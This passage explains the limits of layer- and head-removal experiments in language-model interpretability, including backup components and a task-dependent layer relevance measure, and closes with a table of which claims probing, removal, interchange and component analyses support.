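Removing a whole layer has the same weakness as erasing a property, since a small effect may only mean that another part of the model supplies the same information. Suppose two heads in different layers each add 2 to the entry for singular at the blank, and the model chooses "goes" whenever the total is above 1. Removing either head leaves a total of 2, so the model still chooses "goes", but removing both leaves 0 and it no longer does. A researcher who removed only one head at a time would wrongly conclude that the model needs neither.

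One of the copies may be inactive. Makelov and colleagues cite earlier work in which normally inactive backup components started to contribute once researchers disabled another component. The model with the disabled component then works differently from the model the researcher wanted to explain.

The effect of removing a layer also depends on the task. Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*, removed layers one at a time from GPT-style models and measured

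relevance = 1 − (accuracy without the layer − chance) / (accuracy of the full model − chance)

where accuracy below chance counts as chance. If guessing gives 25%, the full model scores 85% and the model without the layer scores 55%, the layer's relevance is 0.5.

Whether a layer is important or redundant depends on the task. Removing layer 14 of the OLMo model lowered accuracy by about 41% on a set of mathematics problems but by only about 1% on a set of programming tasks. Removing layer 23 of the Mistral model improved accuracy by about 25% on the mathematics problems and lowered it by about 6% on the programming tasks.

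The study also tested a common shortcut, which is to treat a layer as unimportant if its output vectors point in nearly the same direction as its input vectors. Removing layer 16 of OLMo cut accuracy by an average of 66% over ten datasets, although the layer seemed unimportant by this measure. Later layers can amplify a small change into a large one. Hinostroza and colleagues proved that a layer's effect on direction can be arbitrarily small even if the model gets every answer wrong without that layer.

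Removing layers chosen by their effect on accuracy revealed considerable redundancy. LLaMA-3-8B still had over 75% accuracy without 22% of its layers on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose the most plausible continuation of a text. A large drop in accuracy is harder to interpret because the layers above the removed ones receive vectors unlike those they were trained on, as in the tests that removed RoBERTa's bottom six layers.

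### What each kind of result supports

| Kind of result | Claim it supports | Commonest overreach |
|---|---|---|
| **Probe profile:** a probe reads a property best at layer 6 | This type of probe can extract the property most easily from the chosen tokens' vectors at layer 6 | Layer 6 computes the property, or the model uses it there |
| **Difference between models:** the profile peaks earlier in XLNet than in BERT | The property is easiest to extract at different depths in these two trained models | The pre-training objective caused the difference, or the models work through language in a different order |
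| **Removal:** erasing a property at one location harms the output more than suitable controls do | The output depends on something the method erased at that location | Only the named property was lost, or the model makes no use of the property wherever erasing it does no harm |
| **Interchange:** swapping vectors gives the answers that an algorithm predicts | On the tested inputs, the vector acts like the algorithm's intermediate value | The model follows the algorithm on every input, or this location is the best one to edit |
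| **Component-level analysis:** particular heads write a value and others read it | These components form at least part of the mechanism for this task in this model | The account is complete, or it applies to other tasks, models and random seeds |
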